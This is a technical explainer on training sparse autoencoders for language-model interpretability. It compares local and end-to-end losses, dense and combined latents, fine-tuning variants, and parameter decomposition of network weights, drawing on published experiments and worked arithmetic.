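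$$\frac{0 + 3 \cdot 1 + 3\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{3}}{8} \approx 1.12$$

The table compares this with a local SAE, which has to reproduce all six variables. The combination with everything off needs no latent.

| | Separate latents | Average L1 total | Combination latents | Average L1 total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local SAE | 6 | 3.00 | 63 | 1.68 |
| End-to-end SAE | 3 | 1.50 | 7 | 1.12 |

These figures assume that the decoder's offset is zero. If the offset moves to the centre of the eight points, each point is $\sqrt{3}/2$ away from it, and the average for eight combination latents falls to 0.87. The average for separate latents is still 1.5.

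The end-to-end SAE drops the irrelevant variables, which makes its dictionary much smaller, but it still learns combinations of the relevant ones. Each relevant variable is spread over four of the seven latents, and no single latent tracks it.

End-to-end training could even make an SAE more likely to learn latents for combinations of variables. Nostalgebraist argued that a limited dictionary makes such combinations less likely because they need more latents. A local SAE with seven latents has to represent most of the six variables separately to reproduce every vector, while an end-to-end SAE of the same size has room for every combination that matters.

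A smaller dictionary might restore some of the pressure to learn separate latents. In early tests on TinyStories-1M, Braun and colleagues found that a dictionary five times the dimension of the residual stream, instead of 60 times, was enough for a good balance between L0 and cross-entropy. They didn't test whether the smaller dictionaries separated variables, since that wasn't their aim.

As before, this arithmetic shows which solution has the lowest loss. Training may not find it, as the SAEs in Plascencia's experiments did not.

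### Weak features and absorbed features

Under the end-to-end loss, a weak dense feature can get a latent if later layers are sensitive to it.

End-to-end training could also help a TopK SAE represent weaker features that affect the output. Suppose $k = 2$ and two large features that don't affect the output are active on many of the same tokens as a weaker one that does. A local SAE uses both of its active latents for the large features. An end-to-end SAE can leave those out and use one of its latents for the weaker feature.

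The effect on absorption depends on which features the network uses. If later layers respond to "animal" but never to "elephant", an end-to-end SAE doesn't need an "elephant" latent, and without one, nothing creates a gap in the "animal" latent. If they respond to both, the proof by Chanin and colleagues applies unchanged, because a perfect reconstruction leaves the network's output the same.

The available evidence on absorption is discouraging. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* tested TopK SAEs trained throughout on a loss that combined KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer. These SAEs did notably worse on a standard measure of absorption than SAEs with similar cross-entropy trained mostly on squared error. They also did worse on three tests of whether changing a few latents alters one concept without disturbing others.

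The paper suggests that correlated training batches may cause the difference. End-to-end training has to process whole texts in order, whereas ordinary training can shuffle activation vectors from many texts. But all the SAEs in this comparison saw the same data in the same order, so correlated batches explain the difference only if they harm end-to-end training more. The paper also suggests that end-to-end latents may be more faithful to the network but harder to interpret.

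### Position and confidence

Dense latents in Gemma track several kinds of signal, and an output-based loss should affect them differently. No study seems to have measured how end-to-end training affects the latents that track position or those that control the output's entropy, so the predictions here are inferred from the loss.

GPT-2 adds information about token position to the residual stream only at the start, so attention in later layers has to get it from the SAE's reconstruction. An end-to-end SAE should therefore keep the positional information that affects the output and drop finer distinctions, such as whether a token is the 700th or the 710th.

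The downstream SAE can represent position without a dense latent. A latent for words that open a sentence is active only near the start of one, so its direction can also encode "early in the sentence" with little increase in the training loss. This could be one reason the downstream SAE had fewer latents for late positions than the local SAE.

Directions that control entropy should affect an end-to-end SAE's loss even though they barely affect the token scores directly. In the earlier example, removing such a component made the differences between token scores 1.67 times as large. If the network gave two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% before the removal, it would give them about 91% and 9% afterward. The ranking would stay the same, but the KL divergence between the two distributions would be about 0.05.

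Here too, the SAE could preserve the effect without a dense latent. The network rescales the whole vector in the last layer, so only the ratio between the vector's two parts matters. The decoder's offset can supply a fixed component of length 1 in the direction that doesn't affect the scores, without reducing sparsity. If the part that affects the scores originally has length 3 and the other part has length 4, the SAE's latents need a combined length of 0.75. If the lengths are 3 and 2, they need 1.5. The output is the same, and the sizes of these latents now encode the network's confidence.

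Local training would prevent an SAE from encoding confidence in the sizes of its latents, because it penalises errors in length. End-to-end training constrains length much less. At layer 10 of GPT-2, excluding the first token, reconstructions were on average 15% as long as the original activations for the plain end-to-end SAE and 32% for the downstream version, compared with 91% for the local SAE. The end-to-end SAEs therefore don't preserve the original lengths, but this doesn't show that they use the sizes of their latents to encode confidence.

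### A direction that the network hardly uses

There is direct evidence for the first principal component. Braun and colleagues mapped the latents of their layer 10 SAEs and found a region with 593 latents from the local SAE and only 2 from the downstream version. Those 593 latents made up nearly 2% of the local SAE's live dictionary. They had no obvious meaning in common, but they all pointed partly away from the first principal component. Shi and colleagues cite this case to show that the choice of loss changes which directions receive latents.

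This component is almost exactly the direction of the very large activations on the first token of each text. Markers between documents have smaller outliers in the same direction, and all other tokens have values of ordinary size. Braun and colleagues measured how well each SAE preserved the component by correlating its value before and after reconstruction. The local SAE preserved it well, but for the downstream SAE the correlation was 0.996 on the first token and only 0.262 elsewhere.

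They then tested whether the network depends on the component by replacing its value on every token except the first with its value on a token from another text. The output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading components. So the local SAE was using hundreds of latents partly to reproduce a quantity whose exact value had little effect on the output.

The test doesn't show that the network could work without the component. The replacement values came from real text, so the component kept its usual range. Setting it to zero might have done more harm, for example by changing how the network rescales the vector.

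The downstream term could have kept this direction in the dictionary, but the term's weight at layer 10 was very small. Under the published formula and settings, a direction that has no effect on the output and that the residual stream carries unchanged to every later layer would need to be about 12 times as large to get a latent in the downstream SAE at layer 10 as in the local one. At layer 6, it would need to be only about six times as large. An unimportant dense signal may therefore survive more easily in the downstream SAE at layer 6.

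On the first token, where the component is enormous, the plain version's reconstruction at layer 10 was on average 8% as long as the original, while the downstream version's was 99%. The plain version still preserved the network's predictions despite reproducing so little of the massive activation, presumably because rescaling made up for most of the difference.

This is good evidence that end-to-end training can remove an unimportant dense signal, but it comes from one direction in one layer, and Braun and colleagues looked at this region because it stood out on the map. It also does not show whether the SAE gives important dense variables their own latents.

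### How dense are end-to-end latents?

There seems to be no published comparison of how often individual latents are active in local and end-to-end SAEs. But the average density can be calculated from the figures in Braun and colleagues' paper by dividing L0 by the number of live latents.

| SAEs compared at similar | Layer | Local | End-to-end | With downstream reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
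| L0 | 2 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| L0 | 6 | 0.20% | 0.16% | 0.25% |
| L0 | 10 | 0.27% | 0.25% | 0.28% |
| Cross-entropy increase | 2 | 0.18% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| Cross-entropy increase | 6 | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.25% |
| Cross-entropy increase | 10 | 0.49% | 0.25% | 0.28% |

At a similar L0, latents in the downstream version are slightly denser on average than local ones. At a similar cross-entropy increase, the downstream latents are less dense than the local ones at layers 6 and 10. The averages also depend on how many latents die, which varies with the learning rate.

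More importantly, the average density can't show whether any latents are dense. In a dictionary of 20,000 live latents with an L0 of 40, the average density is 0.2%. That average is the same whether every latent is active on 0.2% of tokens, or 40 latents are active on half of all tokens and the rest on 0.1%.

When Braun and colleagues read through latents, the downstream latents for "by" and "at" seemed broader than the local ones. But in another region of the map, they thought downstream latents might be active on fewer tokens, and gave one pair as an example.

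The data for a proper comparison are public, because Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, hosts these dictionaries and shows the density of each latent. For example, a layer 6 latent for web addresses in the downstream SAE is active on 0.588% of tokens. Visitors can sort and filter the latents of the matching local SAE by density. However, the site measures density on passages of 128 tokens, and the SAEs were trained on texts of 1,024. Latents for late positions would look much rarer on the site than they are, so a comparison of dense latents should use longer texts.

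Even a full list of latent densities would be hard to interpret. In the six-variable example, each of the local SAE's 63 combinations occurs on 1.6% of inputs, while each of the end-to-end SAE's seven combinations occurs on 12.5%. All seven end-to-end latents would count as dense, but none would match a variable that is on half the time.

### A variable that GPT-2 uses

A more useful test starts from a variable that the network is known to need. The conference version of Braun and colleagues' paper includes such a test, based on whether a subject is singular or plural. They used four kinds of sentence, with 1,000 examples of each, such as "The athletes that the managers like do". For each SAE, they measured how much of GPT-2's preference for the correct verb form remained when they inserted its reconstructions.

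End-to-end training showed no clear advantage. When a relative clause separated the subject from its verb, the local SAE at layer 10 kept 69% of the preference, the plain end-to-end SAE 89% and the downstream version 84%, at a broadly similar L0. But when a phrase such as "near the cars" separated them, the downstream version at layer 6 kept 79%, compared with 93% for the local SAE.

They also tested whether a few latents carry most of the information. They ranked the layer 6 latents by their effect on the verb, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average values. The plain end-to-end SAE needed comparatively few latents to preserve the preference, while the downstream version needed about as many as the local SAE.

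The result for the plain version is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that the SAE has a latent for "plural". A small set of latents for particular kinds of noun could preserve the verb form equally well on such uniform sentences. The downstream version is more stable and follows the network's computations more closely, but there is no sign that it made this variable easier to isolate.

### Same behaviour, different latents

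Good performance doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned particular features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random SAEs changed the network's output about as little as fully trained ones, measured by both cross-entropy and KL divergence.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined the same gap by varying the amount of training data. They trained four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same and did not use an end-to-end loss for any of the SAEs.

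They matched latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A match counted as strict only if both methods paired the same two latents, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 each time.

| Strict matches with the full-data SAE, Gemma 2 2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

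The smaller runs nevertheless preserved the network's predictions nearly as well as the full-data SAE. A ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents scored 0.993 when trained on 5 million vectors and 0.995 when trained on 500 million. But scores on this scale look high because the baseline is zeroed activations. The difference is less trivial when measured from a perfect score, since the smaller run fell short by 0.7% and the larger by 0.5%.

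The match rates are also hard to judge without knowing how well two full-data SAEs would match. Ghosh and colleagues didn't vary the random seed. Two of their three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests the SAEs started from the same weights. If so, the match rates would probably be lower with different seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved conditions under which SAEs trained on different amounts of data should converge on the same latents. The proof requires enough data, successful training, and that every solution with the lowest possible loss contains the same latents, in any order. Plain end-to-end SAEs may not meet this last condition, since their latents differ so much between seeds. If many dictionaries share the lowest loss, more data would not make different training runs learn the same latents.

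The downstream term made latents agree across seeds, but those latents could still fail to match the network's variables. In the six-variable example, the combinations have a lower loss than the separate variables, so successful training would find combinations every time.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The simplest decisive test would use a small network whose variables the researchers choose. They could give it six independent variables and a task that depends on three, then train all three types of SAE with various penalties, dictionary sizes and seeds. The penalty argument fails to predict what training does if the end-to-end SAEs learn one latent for each relevant variable, and holds if reading off each variable takes about four latents.

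A test on a real language model would need SAEs matched on both L0 and cross-entropy increase. Sun and colleagues' control matched only the number of latents. Researchers could count how many latents it takes to predict known dense variables, such as position in the sentence and the entropy of the output. They could also remove the dense latents from each reconstruction and compare the damage with that from removing sparse latents that explain the same amount of variance.

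Comparing individual dense latents between SAEs could be misleading. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine ordinary SAEs with different seeds, many latents that appeared in only one SAE were active more often than those that appeared in all nine. Comparing the subspaces the dense latents span would be more reliable.

Researchers could check whether latents combine simpler features by using a meta-SAE, a method from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). A meta-SAE is a second SAE that breaks the first one's decoder directions into sparse sums of simpler directions. If nine latents represent the nine pairings of three colours and three shapes, a meta-SAE might recover the individual colours and shapes. Finding more dense latents in an end-to-end SAE would be good evidence that it had recovered variables only if a meta-SAE didn't break those latents down.

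## Which later methods have built on or replaced end-to-end training?

In later work, some researchers kept SAEs but looked for ways to preserve the information that matters while using less compute. Others, including Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who had helped develop end-to-end SAEs, began to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations.

### A short fine-tune

Full end-to-end training is slow, and it can't reuse stored activation vectors. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Adam Karvonen limited this expense to the end of training. He trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens, then on squared error and KL divergence together for the last 25 million. The loss in this second phase is

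$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where both quantities are averages over the current batch. The weight $\alpha$ has to count as a constant when training computes how to adjust the SAE. Otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out, and the second term would just be the squared error again.

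If a batch has a squared error of 200 and a KL divergence of 0.4, $\alpha$ is 500 and the loss is 200, the same as under ordinary training. A sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training therefore keeps roughly the same strength. The balancing also makes a 1% cut in the KL divergence count as much as a 1% cut in the squared error. The original end-to-end SAEs used a fixed weight chosen by hand, which is hard to reuse on a new model. Karvonen saw the ratio between the two losses vary from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations.

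He tested the method on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. The fine-tune removed 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy increase. On Gemma, with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, the fine-tune did at least as well as full end-to-end training on the same data, in about half the time. With 20 active latents it did worse, and training had not fully converged. With 160 active latents, SAEs trained on squared error alone matched the fully end-to-end ones, so the choice of loss may matter less when more latents can be active.

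The savings grow when researchers train several SAEs on the same activations. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, running the language model could take up to 48 times as much computation with full end-to-end training.

Karvonen captured more than half of the benefit with a much smaller change to the SAE, an adapter that added only a rank-2 matrix to its weights. The adapter could move the dictionary's directions only within a single shared plane, so it couldn't replace thousands of irrelevant latents with useful ones. Small modules placed after the SAE also achieved about 60% of the gain, but adding them to a fine-tuned SAE helped little. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple, easily corrected source of error. For these TopK SAEs, that weakens the argument that local training performs worse mainly because it learns the wrong latents.

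*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the SAE fixed and adapts the language model to it. Karvonen's fine-tune performed slightly better, and it doesn't change the language model, which the SAE is supposed to explain.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects on interpretability when Karvonen evaluated the SAEs with SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. ReLU SAEs got better at predicting a concept from a single latent and at changing one attribute, such as a city's location, without changing others. They got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, but they got better at removing the correlation and worse at editing attributes. Correlated training batches may not explain the declines, since using 32 texts per batch instead of 2 made little difference to the fine-tuned TopK SAEs.

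Like full end-to-end training, the fine-tuning corrects the measure of importance, but it does not train the SAE to split a "giraffe" latent into separate variables or to stop dividing a circle into arcs.

### Protecting what probes can read

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a loss to preserve anything a linear probe could extract from the activations. "Decoder" here means the probe, not the SAE's own decoder.

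Let the rows of $X$ be the activation vectors for a group of tokens, and let $y$ hold one target value for each token. Ridge regression fits a probe while penalising large weights. Its predictions are $K_X y$, where

$$K_X = X(X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1}X^\top$$

and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. A second probe, fitted to the reconstructions $\hat{X}$ with the same targets, predicts $K_{\hat{X}}\,y$. The readout distortion is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions, as a share of the first set's squared size. Training adds this distortion, measured on random targets, to the usual squared error.

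The new term changes how much different features count. Suppose two features of size 1 have directions at right angles and are never active together. In one group of tokens, the first is active 100 times and the second 4 times. Leaving out the first adds 100 to the squared error, and leaving out the second adds 4. With $\mu = 1$, the corresponding costs in readout distortion (before dividing by the size of the predictions) are

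$$\left(\frac{100}{101}\right)^2 \approx 0.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^2 = 0.64$$

The second feature now counts for nearly as much as the first. A feature of size 0.2 that is active on 100 tokens would contribute the same 0.64, because its squared values also add up to 4. The method should therefore help with weak dense features, but it helps rare ones just as much.

With random targets, high-variance features still come first. A researcher who knows which variables matter can change the order by giving those variables' targets more weight. In the example, doubling the weight on the second feature raises its loss to 1.28. On synthetic data, Deshpande found that weighting a chosen family of targets reduced their distortion by 25% without worsening the reconstructions.

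The main test used the residual stream of GPT-2 small after block 8. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each, with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. The SAEs in a pair had the same starting weights and data order, and only one used the readout term. That term lowered distortion on new text by 10.6% to 11.4%, while the reconstruction error fell by less than 0.4%. Weighting the term more heavily cut distortion by 24% but raised the reconstruction error by about 7%. The readout term made each SAE training step 21% slower, but it doesn't require running the later layers.

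The random targets in this test are arbitrary patterns over 128 tokens, so results on them are weak evidence about any particular concept. The new SAEs preserved about two-thirds of the targets noticeably better and 9% to 10% noticeably worse.

Deshpande also warns that preserving probe predictions doesn't show that the network can use the reconstruction. Researchers can fit a new probe to the reconstructions, but the network's later layers are fixed. If an SAE rotated every activation vector in the same way, new probes would make the same predictions, but the later layers would read the wrong directions. The squared-error term discourages such a rotation but doesn't guarantee that the network will behave the same way.

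Tests with the reconstructions inserted into GPT-2 support the warning. On ordinary web text, the KL divergence from the original output was 1% to 3% lower than with the standard SAEs. But on prompts where GPT-2 must choose the correct one of two names, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower.

There is no sign that the latents became cleaner either. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160m, probes limited to five latents did slightly worse on the SAE trained with the new loss. This is unsurprising because the readout term depends only on the reconstruction, which a "giraffe" latent can make perfect. Deshpande's method therefore reduces the emphasis on high-variance directions but doesn't address hidden variables or artificial pieces.

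### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more radical change, an early form of parameter decomposition. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. One component might hold the weights that store a single fact, even if those weights are spread over several layers.

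The components have to meet three requirements. The first is faithfulness, which means that they add up to the original weights, so training penalises any difference between their sum and those weights.

Minimality means that each input needs as few components as possible. The method estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the most influential ones, and runs the network with only their sum as its weights. Training then pushes the output to match the original network's. In some experiments, training also matches some hidden activations, because the components, like plain end-to-end SAEs, could otherwise reach the same output through a different computation.

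Simplicity means that each component contains as little machinery as possible. Without this requirement, the whole network could count as one component. The method penalises an approximation of each component's rank, the number of independent directions its matrices read from and write to.

The method was tested on the toy network that stores five sparse features in two dimensions. Each feature uses only one column of the weight matrix, so the correct components are the five columns. The learned components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two components because the matrix has rank two.

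The result shows that the method can recover features in superposition, but it doesn't test dense features. The method also kept the biases, the constants each layer adds, together in one component that was always active.

### Why combinations are harder to hide in weights

These three requirements don't rule out a giraffe component. Suppose a layer with weight matrix $W$ reads Bushnaq's fifty variables, and let $x_G$ be the activation vector for a giraffe, with 25 of the variables on. The rank-one component

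$$\frac{1}{25}\,W x_G x_G^\top$$

gives exactly the right output for a giraffe, so one component does the work of 25. A decomposition could have one of these for every animal, plus an inactive leftover component that makes the sum equal to $W$.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe an extreme case of this problem, in which every training example has its own component. To rule this out, they require that the components an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Leaving any of these components in must therefore not change the output either.

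An animal component fails this test if the animals share variables. Suppose an elephant has 20 of the giraffe's 25 variables on, plus 5 others. If the elephant component stays in while the network processes a giraffe, it adds 0.8 times the layer's whole output for an elephant. A component for a single variable that giraffes lack, such as trunk length, adds nothing. The giraffe component still replaces 25 active components with 1, but the loss now also includes the large error from the elephant component. SAE training has no such test, because an inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, whatever its direction.

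The same requirement discourages tiling. If a layer reads a position on a circle, 24 components could each handle a narrow arc, but leaving the neighbouring components in would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction. Two components, one for each axis of the plane, handle every position without this problem.

In principle, parameter decomposition addresses all three faults. It measures importance by the effect on the network's output, penalises components that contain several variables, and doesn't need to split continuous quantities into pieces.

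### Decomposing a whole language model

Two papers extended the method before researchers applied it to a whole language model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it easier to scale and avoided shrinking the learned weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then recovered a known two-step circuit for copying repeated text.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention and feed-forward weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into rank-one parts and trained a second network to estimate how important each part is for every token, from 0 to 1. During training, a part with importance 1 stayed fully on, while one with importance 0 could take any strength from zero to full. They set these strengths partly at random and partly by searching for the most damaging combination, then penalised the KL divergence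 between the resulting output and the original model's.

The decomposition used about 10,000 parts in total and 205 per token. With only those 205, the model's cross-entropy rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The model had reached that level after 12% of its training compute.

The decomposition showed little sign of feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many parts available, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, and found that the number of latents transcoders used grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

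The comparison also revealed a problem with end-to-end training. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers with transcoders trained to preserve the model's output. The best transcoders trained on the original activations raised cross-entropy by only 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by about 3 when each received activations already altered by the earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on altered activations also did badly on the original ones. Both kinds had adapted to their training conditions instead of learning what each layer computes. The decomposition raised cross-entropy by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test, so it was less accurate than the best transcoders under their training conditions but much more reliable across tests.

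One weakness of the method is that parts it treats as unimportant can together change the output a lot. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination of these parts gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 320-step search gave 40, which means the output was completely different. Some of this failure may be acceptable, since a long search can add up many tiny interference effects that would normally cancel, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

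Training with different random seeds also produced quite different parts. The average cosine similarity between best matches across seeds was about 0.5 for the directions that parts read and write, compared with 0.81 for the output directions of ordinary transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, we can't treat any one decomposition as the definitive list of the network's mechanisms.

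In a LessWrong post from May 2026, they wrote that the approach was more or less ready to apply at scale to models people care about. The compute required may be an obstacle. Based on the published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

### Mechanisms that are always in use

Because parameter decomposition also tries to use few parts per input, it could have the same trouble with density as SAEs. In fact, it penalises frequently used parts slightly more. If $s$ tokens in a batch need a part fully, the penalty for each of those tokens is proportional to

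$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + s)$$

Bushnaq and colleagues used batches of 32,768 tokens, so the penalty per token rises from 5.2 for a part needed on 1% of tokens to 8.5 for a part needed on every token. This increase is meant to separate unrelated mechanisms that share a part, and it is much milder than the density penalty that Smith and colleagues used to remove dense latents.

The method kept parts that are almost always in use. In one attention layer, one part matters on 96.7% of tokens and another on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues removed parts of the matrix that contains the first part, and only removing the first part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The method can therefore find a dense mechanism and represent it with dedicated parts.

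It is harder to separate two dense mechanisms in the same weight matrix. Suppose one reads direction $v_1$ and writes $u_1$, and the other reads $v_2$ and writes $u_2$. Their sum can be split in more than one way:

$$u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top = u_1(v_1 + v_2)^\top + (u_2 - u_1)v_2^\top$$

Both sides have two rank-one parts, but the parts on the right mix the mechanisms. If every token uses both mechanisms, every token requires both parts in either version. The output and the penalty are then the same, so training does not favor the correct split.

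If each mechanism is used on a share $d$ of tokens, independently of the other, the correct version needs $2d$ parts per token on average. The mixed version needs $3d - d^2$, because its first part is needed whenever either mechanism is used. The excess, as a proportion of the correct version's total, is $(1 - d)/2$, which is 25% when $d$ is 0.5 but only 1.5% when $d$ is 0.97. The density problem therefore returns, but it becomes serious only when mechanisms are used on almost all tokens, far above the usual 10% threshold for a dense latent.

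A commenter in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* similarly expected the method to struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. They thought separating the circuits would be much easier if they were sometimes inactive, unless they were always active at the same times.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the method's measure of importance still mostly treats a part as either needed or not, although parts affect the output to different degrees. A mechanism that makes a small difference on every token could therefore seem unimportant on most of them. They suggest replacing the single importance value with a cut-off that researchers can adjust, so that one decomposition could give a short, rough account of a prediction or a longer, more exact one.
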